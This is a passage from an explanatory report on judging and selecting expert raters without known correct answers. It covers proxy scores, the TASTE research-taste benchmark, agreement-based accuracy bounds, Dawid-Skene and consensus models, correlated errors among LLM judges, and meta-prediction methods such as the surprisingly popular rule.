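Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, worked out when proxy scores are fair and tested them on data from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. The proxy must be unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, but it doesn't have to be accurate on every question. A rater's expected proxy score is then twice the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability, plus an amount that depends only on how noisy the proxy is. Because that amount is the same for every rater, the expected scores rank raters correctly.

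In the tournament data, proxy scores were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. An event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so its outcome is a very noisy guide to that probability, while the average of many forecasts may be quite close to it. With hundreds of questions, luck in the outcomes matters less, and ordinary scores have the advantage of being based on what actually happened.

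If the panel is biased, proxy scores favor reviewers who share its bias. Suppose impressive technical detail leads a panel to give a plan a 70% chance when the true chance is 40%. A reviewer who says 70% gets a perfect proxy score of 0, and a reviewer who says 40% gets 0.18. Their expected Brier scores would be 0.66 and 0.48, so the proxy ranks the less accurate reviewer first. Ranking the golfers by distance from their group's average relied on the same principle, but the golfers had little reason to be biased.

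People paid by proxy score may start to guess what the others will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes two experiments with such payments. In one, on unlikely events, proxy rewards improved people's accuracy about as much as Brier scores did. In the other, participants predicted the box office revenues of Australian films and earned more when they were close to the median answer. They did better than random guessing, but the same people were much more accurate on other questions where the researchers compared their answers with the real revenues. The questions differed, and it is unclear how well participants understood the reward, so the gap may have little to do with the payment rule.

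### What each step added in TASTE

*TASTE* shows how much a developer can raise agreement between raters on a task where they start out agreeing at close to chance. The researchers saw three proposals at a time, all answering the same research question, and scored each from 1 to 5. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, then spent an hour in discussion in pairs. Two pairs worked on each question, so Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher with people outside their discussion.

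| Preferences kept | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points, same question | 46% | 83% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least two points, different questions | 59% | 79% |

Discussion alone did not raise agreement with outsiders, which was 53% before and 49% after. Agreement fell among preferences held with weak or medium confidence and rose only among those held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Each of those figures comes from about 60 or 70 comparisons, so a nine-point difference could easily be luck. The 83% comes from only 18 comparisons.

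Baig and colleagues also averaged each researcher's original score with the discussion partner's, to test whether discussion did more than cancel out noise. Agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging, and they conclude that the conversations added something new. That is plausible, particularly since the two-point filter had a much larger effect after discussion than before, but the averaging test used only 44 comparisons.

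No proposal appears in more than ten of the final 92 pairs. Estimated agreement was 77%, but most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often nobody else had scored both. For those pairs, Baig and colleagues compared scores from two different outside researchers, one for each proposal, to see which was higher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Applying the ten-pair limit in other ways would have given estimates from 70% to 82%.

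Nobody carried out the proposals, so the effect of these steps on accuracy could not be measured. Discussion is the step most likely to have improved it. An AI model used transcripts of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements by cause. It attributed 17% to one researcher misreading the proposal and another 9% to one not knowing about relevant earlier work. Correcting such mistakes should improve judgments. But a persuasive partner can talk someone out of a correct view, and the same bad argument may persuade two pairs from the same research community.

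The filters for confidence and score gap, by contrast, leave raters' judgments unchanged and remove the pairs on which people are unsure. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 50% of the time on the rest. Keeping only the easier half raises their agreement from 66% to 82%. But agreement would also be 82% if the half that was kept consisted of deceptive pairs that raters got right only 10% of the time. Koriat's experiments suggest this is a real danger, since people feel most confident when they give the answer that most others give.

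Baig and colleagues sometimes treat agreement as a sign of quality. They collected judgments on 24 further questions from four of the researchers, but left them out because they thought the data were worse, "since it had much lower agreement". The proposals came from a slightly different process, so the data may really have been worse. But low agreement could also mean that those proposals were closer in merit.

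Keeping only the items that experts agree on can also make a test useless for distinguishing between raters. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts choose the better of two designs, texts or technical items, and kept the pairs on which at least two experts agreed. In three of the four subject areas, the experts were unanimous, and all five AI models tested also got everything right after the researchers randomized the order of the options. Before that, the preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a rater who always picked the first item would have appeared to agree almost perfectly with the experts.

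### Can agreement rank the TASTE researchers?

Baig and colleagues report how often each of ten researchers agreed with outsiders before discussion. The rates range from 45% to 61%, but each is based on only 12 to 53 comparisons. With samples that small, ten equally skilled researchers would typically differ by more than these ten did. These rates therefore don't give a developer a reason to prefer any of the ten, although some may well be better than others.

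Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 final labels (38 and 27), mainly because the filters favour people who report strong confidence and use the whole scale. Four supplied none. If the two main contributors share an unusual preference, the benchmark will reward it.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original study, matched 60% of the benchmark's labels. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with newer models, and two scored near chance while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Low scores may mean that the models are poor judges of safety research, or that they differ from these researchers on questions where the researchers are wrong or where there is no right answer.

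*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgment by results instead. A model designs a series of experiments on one of eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent runs them. *TasteVal* then measures how much computing the experiments need to reach the best human expert's score on that problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This doesn't prove the *TASTE* labels wrong, because designing experiments with feedback is a different skill from choosing between written proposals, but it does show that agreement with experts is a poor target once a model may be better than they are.

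### Consensus as evidence of expertise

Psychologists have debated for decades whether experts ought to agree. Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement between experts is necessary for expertise. The accounting researcher Alison Ashton reported in 1985 that consensus and accuracy were correlated in professional judgments, much as Kurvers and colleagues later found. Weiss and Shanteau objected that experts can agree and still be wrong.

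Simple arithmetic supports both sides. When two raters give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at most one of them is right. When they give the same answer, they may both be right. If they agree on a share g of items, their average accuracy can't be higher than

g + (1 − g)/2 = (1 + g)/2.

Einhorn was right that experts who disagree a lot can't all be good. Their disagreement limits how accurate they can be on average, even if their mistakes are correlated or their skill differs. Before discussion, the *TASTE* researchers agreed 53% of the time, so if one proposal in each pair was better, they were right at most 76.5% of the time on average.

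With two options, their average accuracy also can't be lower than (1 − g)/2. It must be between 25% and 75% if the raters agree on half of the items, and can be anywhere from 0 to 100% if they agree on all of them. Higher agreement therefore allows higher accuracy but doesn't rule out low accuracy, which is Weiss and Shanteau's point. To infer accuracy from agreement, a developer has to assume something about how raters make mistakes.

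The same calculation applies to less speculative work. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by people in their own field. Reviewing a model's work took them 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. They agreed 71% of the time, so their average accuracy can be at most 85.5%. If they were equally skilled and their mistakes were independent, they would be right about 82% of the time.

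OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. This rate doesn't establish that the grader is worse than a person, because a grader that detected errors the professionals missed would also agree with them less often. OpenAI still recommends comparison by human experts and doesn't consider its grader a full substitute.

For choosing raters, Einhorn's condition is most useful as a warning about the panel. If agreement is low, the developer knows that somebody is often wrong, but not who. On a task where most people do well, a rater who disagrees with a panel that otherwise agrees is probably the weak one. Before rejecting that rater, the developer can ask them to explain a few of their disagreements, because a rater who finds a real flaw that everyone else missed is more valuable than another who agrees with the majority.

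### Mistakes and differences in values

Judging raters by their agreement assumes that one answer is correct, but raters often disagree because they want different things. Suppose two reviewers both correctly give one research plan 5 for importance and 2 for feasibility, and another plan 3 for importance and 4 for feasibility. The first reviewer puts 70% of the weight on importance, scores the plans 4.1 and 3.3, and prefers the first plan. The second puts 70% on feasibility, scores them 2.9 and 3.7, and prefers the second plan.

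Einhorn, as Kurvers and colleagues recount, distinguished two kinds of agreement. Experts agree "in fact" if they make the same decisions, and "in principle" if they agree about which information matters and how much weight it should have. The two reviewers read the plans identically but disagree in principle. Agreement statistics only count decisions, so they would treat these reviewers the same as two people who had misread the plans.

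In *TASTE*, 21% of the disagreements came from raters weighting importance, feasibility and novelty differently, so perhaps a fifth of the disagreements don't show who is the better judge. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. Those questions have correct answers, even though nobody knows them yet. These shares are rough, because an AI model sorted the disagreements and put nearly a fifth of them in a residual category.

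The models may also have scored poorly partly because they weighted criteria differently from the researchers. Fable 5's preferences correlated at 0.75 with its own ratings of the proposals' importance, but only 0.12 with its ratings of their novelty. The researchers' labels correlated at 0.23 with the same importance ratings and 0.36 with the same novelty ratings. Because Fable 5 produced these ratings, the researchers may instead have had a different idea of what was important.

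In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) review 346 papers on data labelling and argue that common statistical methods wrongly treat differences in background and values as noise. For example, people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and men's ratings of street safety miss risks that women notice. A developer that selected raters by agreement would tend to remove whichever group was in the minority.

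A labelling project can produce agreement that doesn't reflect the raters' own judgments. Workers who fear losing pay may give the answers they think the client wants. Raters who check a model's suggested label instead of choosing their own tend to accept it if it looks plausible. If ten raters all see the same suggestion, their agreement partly measures the model's influence on them.

The argument is strong for questions such as what counts as offensive, where raters' reactions are part of what the developer needs to know. It is much weaker for questions such as whether a proof contains a gap or a citation supports a claim, because misreading a passage is an error rather than a minority perspective. Most tasks that developers give to specialists contain both kinds of question, so developers have to separate them.

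Follow-up questions can often show whether two raters disagree because one made a mistake or because they value different things. The developer can show both raters the passages that each relied on and ask them to judge again. If one changes their answer after seeing something they had overlooked, the disagreement was probably a mistake. If both describe the plan they are judging the same way and still disagree, they probably value different things. It also helps to repeat some questions without telling the raters, because a careless rater will often contradict their own earlier answer, while someone with unusual values will give the same unusual answer again.

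It is better still to ask raters from the start for separate estimates of how likely a plan is to produce a clear result, how much the result would matter, and how much of the work others have already done. The developer can then choose the weights openly and apply the same ones to every plan. It can compare raters on their estimates of success, where agreement is at least some evidence of skill. For questions about what matters, it should decide whose values it wants represented and recruit those people, without ranking them by how often they agree.

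## Estimating each rater's error rate from the pattern of answers

Two raters' agreement rate doesn't show which of them is more accurate, but a third rater can help. If all three make their mistakes independently, the agreement rates of the three pairs are enough to work out each rater's accuracy, even if nobody knows any of the correct answers. Latent-class models do this by treating the correct answers as unknown quantities and estimating them together with every rater's error rates.

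### Three raters and three agreement rates

Suppose three reviewers judge the same long series of pairs of research plans, and each has the same chance of being right whichever plan is better. If a reviewer is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for somebody who guesses and 1 for somebody who is never wrong. For each pair of reviewers, let c be twice their agreement rate, minus 1. By the earlier formula for two raters who make mistakes independently,

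c12 = a1 × a2,

and the same holds for the other two pairs. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 cancels a2 and a3 and leaves a1 squared, so

a1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23).

If reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a1 is √0.64 = 0.8, so reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time. The corresponding formulas give 80% for reviewer 2 and 70% for reviewer 3.

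The calculation needs a lot of data. With 100 pairs of plans, the estimate for reviewer 1 would typically be off by about 8 percentage points, and with 1,000 pairs by about 2.5. If the developer knew which plans were better, about 15 pairs would give an estimate as accurate as those 100 do.

Raters who are close to chance need far more comparisons. In *TASTE*, researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before discussion, which makes c only 0.06. With 100 comparisons per pair of raters, luck typically moves c by 0.1, so the estimates would be worthless.

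### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Raters often make one kind of mistake more than another. A cautious reviewer may catch nearly every faulty output but also flag many good ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gives a general method for such cases, developed for errors in patients' medical records. It estimates a separate set of error rates for each rater under each possible correct answer.

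Chest X-ray readings show how the algorithm works. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes three experienced readers who independently checked the X-rays of 1,692 asbestos mine and mill workers for thickening of the lung lining.

1. **Guess the answers.** The majority opinion is a reasonable start. At least two readers saw thickening in 76 men, so the first guess is that those 76 have it and the other 1,616 don't.
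2. **Calculate each reader's error rates as if the guesses were right.** Reader 1 saw nothing in 11 of the 76 men, a miss rate of 14.5%, and reported thickening in 23 of the other 1,616, a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.
3. **Revise the answers using those rates.** Take a man in whom only reader 1 saw thickening. The chance that a man has thickening and gets this combination of readings is 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158 = 0.00152. The chance that he is healthy and gets it is 0.955 × 0.0142 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.01289. The probability that he has thickening is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or about 11%.
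4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.** The man now counts as 0.11 of a case. After one round, reader 1's miss rate rises from 14.5% to about 17%, and it eventually settles at 23.5%.

| Readers who saw thickening | Men | Probability of thickening, first revision | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Only reader 1 | 23 | 11% | 27% |
| Only reader 2 | 59 | 2% | 6% |
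| Only reader 3 | 21 | 10% | 27% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 | 90% | 95% |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 | 98% | 99% |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 | 90% | 95% |
| All three | 34 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The final miss rates are 24%, 36% and 25%, and the false-alarm rates are 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. Reader 2 looks worst on both, but only the difference in false alarms is well supported. The miss rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points because probably fewer than 100 of the men had thickening. A developer trying to find which raters overlook rare faults will have the same problem, even with well over a thousand outputs.

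Accounting for the estimated error rates can also reverse the majority's verdict. In an example adapted from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), a fifth of outputs are faulty. Two raters flag an output and a third calls it fine. The first rater flags 75% of faulty outputs and 40% of good ones, the second flags 65% and 30%, and the third flags 90% and 20%. Given these rates, the probability that the output is faulty is only 11%.

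This treatment is fairer to unusual raters than ranking them by agreement. A rater who flags far too many outputs will often disagree with the panel, but they are probably right when they call an output fine. The algorithm uses the information in those answers. A rater who flags 10% of outputs without reading them may often agree with the panel, but the algorithm gives their answers no weight once it has estimated their error rates accurately.

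Long rating scales make the estimates less stable. With ten possible scores, each rater has 90 error rates, because every correct score has nine wrong alternatives. In one of Dawid and Skene's examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant estimating 60 error rates across the five. Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates are likely to be very unstable except in very large samples. Merging the scores into two or three categories would usually be better.

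Another remedy for scarce data is to start from an assumption about how accurate raters usually are. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, suggests an assumption that amounts to 83% accuracy on two-option tasks. This stabilizes the estimates, but a rater who has judged only a few items will look competent by default.

### When two raters share a heuristic

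Suppose reviewers 2 and 3 both start choosing the longer research plan whenever they are unsure. Reviewer 2 is still right 80% of the time and reviewer 3 is still right 70% of the time, but they now make more of their mistakes on the same pairs, so they agree on 80% of pairs instead of 62%. Reviewer 1 agrees with each of them as often as before.

The value of c23 rises from 0.24 to 0.6, and the formula gives these estimates:

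| Reviewer | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% |

Reviewer 1, the best reviewer, now looks like the worst. The formula attributes all of the agreement between reviewers 2 and 3 to accuracy, so it counts most of reviewer 1's disagreements with them as reviewer 1's mistakes. More data would make the developer more confident in this ranking without correcting it.

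Something similar may have happened with the X-rays. Walter and Irwig note that reader 2 may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but that the results would also fit shared errors by readers 1 and 3. Data from three readers can't show which explanation is right, because the model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each reader and the share of men with thickening) and the eight counts provide only seven independent numbers. Testing the model requires a fourth rater.

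Suppose a fourth reviewer, who is right 75% of the time and shares no mistakes with the others, judges the same plans. This reviewer agrees with reviewers 1, 2 and 3 on 70%, 65% and 60% of pairs. If all four made mistakes independently, c12 × c34, c13 × c24 and c14 × c23 would be equal, because each is the product of all four values of a. The first two come to 0.096 and the third to 0.24, so somebody is sharing mistakes. But there are two possible explanations:

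| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who shares mistakes | Reviewers 2 and 3 | Reviewers 1 and 4 |
| Accuracy of reviewer 1 | 90% | 75% |
| Accuracy of reviewer 2 | 80% | 97% |
| Accuracy of reviewer 3 | 70% | 82% |
| Accuracy of reviewer 4 | 75% | 66% |

If the developer shows the two plans in random order, so that each position holds the better plan half the time, both explanations predict every combination of choices equally often. Reviewing more plans therefore could not decide between them. Adding a fifth reviewer who makes independent mistakes would make the second explanation less plausible, because three people would have to share mistakes instead of two, but that explanation would still fit the data perfectly.

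Medical researchers have run into the same problem when evaluating tests. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites Albert and Dodd's finding that models with different assumptions about shared error can fit the data equally well yet give different accuracies. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) doesn't assume that language models make independent errors, since they share so much training data. It therefore gives a range of possible accuracies instead of a single estimate.

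Raters can make the same mistakes even if they share no habits, because some items are harder than others. Suppose three raters are each right on 95% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their true accuracy is 75%, but any two of them agree on 70.5% of items, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 82%.

Some newer models therefore also estimate each item's difficulty. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares with the Dawid-Skene model, gives each rater a single ability score and each item a single difficulty score, but doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the Dawid-Skene model to include how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily its answer can be guessed.

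### Raters worse than chance and raters who change

The three-rater formula has a second solution. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 70%, so the developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that the Dawid-Skene model can handle a few raters who always give the wrong answer, because their answers are informative once reversed. If too many raters are always wrong, the model can't identify the correct answers. Honest raters could cause the same failure if a set of deceptive research plans fools most of them.

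The models also assume that each rater's skill stays the same. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time in the morning and 60% when tired, the estimate will be an average that doesn't describe either condition. The average will also be misleading for a reviewer who knows biology but not statistics if the plans involve both. The developer can fit the model separately to different subjects or weeks, but each fit then has less data. If all the reviewers tire at the same time, their mistakes will cluster on the late items and look like agreement.

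### Finding the people who know the culture

Anthropologists had a similar problem when they interviewed people about unfamiliar subjects, such as the medicinal uses of local plants. They didn't know the correct answers or which informants to trust. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced cultural consensus theory, which estimates both the correct answers and each informant's reliability from the informants' answers. The University of Manchester's *What is Cultural Consensus Analysis?* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

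In the version for true-or-false questions, an informant knows the answer with probability D and otherwise guesses. They are right with probability D + (1 − D)/2, so D is the same quantity as *a* in the three-rater formula. The theory assumes that everyone draws on one shared set of answers. This is reasonable for plant names, since the shared answer is largely what the anthropologist wants to know, but the shared answer about a research plan may be a mistake that is currently popular.

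*Assessing Rater Performance without a "Gold Standard" Using Consensus Theory* (Weller and Mann, 1997) tested the approach on readings of elbow X-rays, comparing the results with patients' follow-up findings. The theory assumes that raters are equally good at recognising positive and negative cases, so the study also used 1,200 simulated data sets to test the effect of breaking that assumption. When raters were highly competent, the estimates of their skill and of the diagnoses were accurate even if the raters leaned towards one answer. This is encouraging, but only for tasks on which most people do well.

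Weller later recommended at least 20 questions, according to teaching notes from Lehigh University, but 20 is too few for choosing between individuals. If ten people were each right 75% of the time, their best and worst scores on 20 questions would typically differ by about 30 percentage points, even when scored against the correct answers. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* raises this concern about the theory's competence estimates, which researchers often take to reflect real differences in knowledge.

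### Strict raters and erratic raters

When raters give scores, two people can see the same quality and still choose different numbers. V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy around the world, faces this with over 3,000 experts. One of its questions asks how free citizens of a country were from political killings, on a scale from 1 to 5. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017), in *IRT models for expert-coded panel data*, compare models that allow for both unreliable experts and different uses of the scale. In one common form of such a model, the probability that expert j gives a score above k is

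Φ(b × z − t),

where z is the true level, b is the expert's reliability, t is the expert's own threshold for going above k, and Φ is the cumulative probability of a bell curve. If a research plan has z = 1 and two reviewers have b = 1, a reviewer whose threshold for the top score is 0.5 will give it 69% of the time, and one whose threshold is 1.5 will give it 31% of the time. A reviewer with b = 0 gives good and bad plans the same mix of scores.

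In simulations based on V-Dem's data, these models did better than simple averages when experts differed in reliability and in how they used the scale. When experts did not differ in these ways, the two methods did about equally well. V-Dem usually has at least five experts for each country and year. Some of them also rate a second country, which helps researchers compare experts who mostly rate different countries. A developer could likewise have reviewers who mostly work on different plans rate some of the same ones.

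Education researchers often use a many-facet Rasch model to separate strict markers from erratic ones. It sets the log-odds of a score k, compared with k − 1, equal to

quality of the work − severity of the marker − difficulty of reaching score k.

To find erratic markers, researchers take the difference between each score a marker gives and the score the model predicts, square it, divide by the predicted variance, and average the results for that marker. The average should be about 1. A much larger value means the marker's scores don't follow the pattern in everyone else's.

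Suppose the model predicts that a reviewer will approve four plans with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. One reviewer approves the first two and gets 0.27 on this check. Another approves the last two and gets 5.7. They are equally severe, since each approves two plans, but the second reviewer's choices are the reverse of what the model predicts. Like agreement statistics, this check compares each reviewer with the panel, so it can flag a careful reviewer when most of the others score plans by length.

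Marquardt and Pemstein acknowledge that shared mistakes are also a problem for expert surveys like V-Dem, and are hard to correct after the ratings are collected. They suggest choosing experts who are unlikely to be biased, or whose biases differ, but add that this is hard to do and to check.

### Measuring and modelling shared error

Recent work on shared error mostly uses language models as raters, because they can judge thousands of items cheaply. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. They set up ten judges by giving each of five small open models two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs with trusted answers, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

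n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

For ten judges the result is 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above about 5.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues did not test people, but experts with the same training could plausibly share errors for similar reasons.

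This measurement requires correct answers for at least a sample of items. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to do without them in *CARE*. Their method uses correlations between judges' scores to separate links between particular judges from hidden factors that affect many judges at once. It normally treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and the others as shared biases. On a set of peer reviews of machine-learning papers, one of those other factors had a correlation of 0.49 with review length.

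With 11 to 20 language models as judges, the best version of the method was the most accurate on five of six sets of classifications and preferences. The Dawid-Skene algorithm can be unreliable with such judges. It beat a simple majority vote on three of the sets, in one case by 70.5% to 60%, but on a set of preferences between chatbot responses it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 70% for the majority vote and 78% for the new method.

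The method's obvious weakness is its assumption that quality is the strongest factor the raters share. In the earlier hypothetical panel, where six of ten reviewers judged by length, the method would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the results against a small set of items that people have rated, but this helps only if those people judge well.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and let this depend on which of the two possible answers is correct. With six language models as judges, their method was right on 90% of questions about whether a passage answered a query, 79% of judgments about toxic comments and 68% of judgments about summaries. A weighted vote that assumed the judges' errors were independent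 was right on 82%, 72% and 61%, respectively.

The method learned from the judges' votes without correct answers, but it has 43 unknowns for six judges, compared with 13 in the Dawid-Skene model, and it used 1,000 to 3,000 items for each task. Few developers could collect that much data from specialists. At 45 minutes for each comparison of research plans, 1,000 comparisons would take one person 750 hours. With five specialists and a hundred plans, a developer can use the Dawid-Skene algorithm to spot someone who is nearly guessing on a task that most of the panel does well, but shouldn't use it to rank the rest.

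Changing the raters' task can still reduce shared error in a small panel. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) examines when it is worth having another rater check an existing label. Suppose the label has a 70% chance of being right, and checkers approve 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. After two independent approvals, the chance that the label is right rises to 95%. But if the checkers share the bias that made a label wrong, they may approve it 90% of the time too. Their approvals then give no information about whether the label is right, so the chance stays at 70% however many people check.

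In such cases, Yang and colleagues show that asking for a new label can sometimes reveal a mistake that repeated checking can't. Their method for choosing between the two assumes that the developer knows how a bias affects each kind of answer, but developers seldom know this about human specialists. They can still easily apply the basic idea by giving a new reviewer both research plans, edited to the same length, without revealing which one the others chose.

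## Asking raters to predict each other

If padded research plans impress most of a panel, a rater who knows this can predict the vote. The impressed raters usually expect everyone to agree with them, because they haven't thought of the objection that leads others to disagree. A developer can look for this difference by asking each rater for a meta-prediction, a forecast of the other raters' answers.

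In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who said no, probably because they knew the capital is Harrisburg, expected to be in the minority. The two groups were about equally confident, so weighting votes by confidence would not have changed the result.

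### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues' rule is to choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose a developer asks a large panel of reviewers whether a research plan is sound, and 65% say yes, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" got 35% of the votes when the reviewers expected 25%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule selects it even though most reviewers said yes.

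To see why this can work, suppose reviewers know from experience that 85% of a panel approves a plan like this if it is sound, and 65% if it is flawed. They don't know which this one is, so they predict an approval rate between 65% and 85%. If they all start by giving such plans a 55% chance of being sound, a reviewer who then judges the plan sound should raise that to 62% and predict 77% approval. A reviewer who judges it flawed should lower it to 34% and predict 72%. The average prediction is about 75%, which is higher than the 65% approval a flawed plan will get and lower than the 85% a sound one will get.

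Raters' votes and confidence can't replace their predictions of each other's votes. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical questions that produce identical votes and confidence but have different correct answers.

| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
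| Correct answer | No | Yes |

In tests with 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The art questions show that a majority can do worse than its average member. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and voting counted that shared knowledge again with each vote.

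The rule needs a large panel, because luck can easily move a small panel's vote by ten points. In the flawed-plan example, the rule would give the right answer about 88% of the time with 20 reviewers but only 57% with five. It also can't correct for evidence that misleads everybody.

### From answers to people

The same reasoning gives a way to score individuals. In the example, a reviewer's meta-prediction misses the actual vote by

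(85% − 65%) × the probability that the reviewer gives to the wrong answer.

If the plan is flawed, the reviewers who voted yes mispredict the vote by 12 points and those who voted no by 7. Ranking reviewers by the size of these errors therefore ranks them by how strongly they believe the truth, even though the developer doesn't know it. Prelec and colleagues prove that vote predictions can also identify the best-informed people on multiple-choice questions.

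The proof assumes that people start with the same beliefs and know how a panel would vote in each case. Differences in prediction accuracy can also be small. If a panel approves 85% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones, even a reviewer who is certain of the wrong answer will predict an approval rate that is off by only 5 percentage points.

Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, instead weight people by the gap between their own forecast and their meta-prediction. A reviewer who gives a plan a 30% chance of success but expects the others to average 70% gets eight times the weight of one who says 65% and also expects 70%. The first reviewer probably has information the others lack. But someone with an eccentric theory who knows nobody else believes it would get the same weight.

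### Rewarding honest answers

These methods assume that raters report what they think. A rater could help a favoured answer win by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method from 2004, is meant to make honesty pay. A rater's score is

log(actual share of the rater's answer / predicted share of that answer) + the sum over all answers of actual share × log(rater's prediction / actual share).

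The predicted share in the first part is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first part rewards surprisingly popular answers, and the second rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers. In the example, reviewers who call the flawed plan flawed get 0.36 − 0.01 = 0.35, and those who call it sound get −0.15 − 0.04 = −0.19.

Each rater gets the highest expected score by answering honestly if everyone else does too. This holds when there are many raters and they have a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before they look at the item. The developer doesn't need to know those beliefs.

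Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays each rater according to how well their answer predicts the answer of a randomly chosen peer. It doesn't ask for meta-predictions, but in the original version the developer has to know the common prior. In the example, the developer would turn a "yes" into a forecast that the peer has a 77% chance of saying yes, and a "no" into a forecast of 72%. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual answer. A reviewer who thinks the plan is flawed expects a 72% chance that the peer says yes, so answering "no" gives them the highest expected payment.

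However, reviewers would score higher if they all said yes without reading anything. Each would then get log(0.77) = −0.26 every time, compared with an average of −0.55 for honest work. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that honesty is only one of many equilibria in peer prediction, and that uninformative equilibria can give scores at least as high.

### How well meta-predictions identify skilled people

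Martinie and colleagues tested their weights on 500 true-or-false science statements at five levels of difficulty. They analysed answers from 459 people, after excluding 41 who admitted to cheating. Each person judged 100 statements, giving a probability that each was true and predicting the average probability that others would give. The researchers made the weighted forecast and a simple average more extreme in the same way, and the weighted forecast then scored 6.2 points higher on a 100-point accuracy scale. Its advantage was largest on the hardest statements and unclear on the easiest, where most people probably knew the answers. It had no significant advantage on a separate set of basketball forecasts, and the researchers suspect that none of those forecasters were experts.

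A better group forecast doesn't prove that the weights went to the right people. Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd*. They developed a version of the surprisingly popular rule that also uses confidence, and found that people who were right more often on similar problems contributed more to its decisions. Their version also outperformed the original rule across 500 problems.

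*The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* (Zhang, Jahani and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule, which chooses between "true" and "false" by taking the answer of the group that better predicted everyone's average estimate. In Wilkening and colleagues' data from 89 people on 50 state capitals, this rule made 2 errors, compared with 24 for majority voting. When a person's prediction of the average estimate was 10 points further off, their own answer was about 8 percentage points more likely to be wrong.

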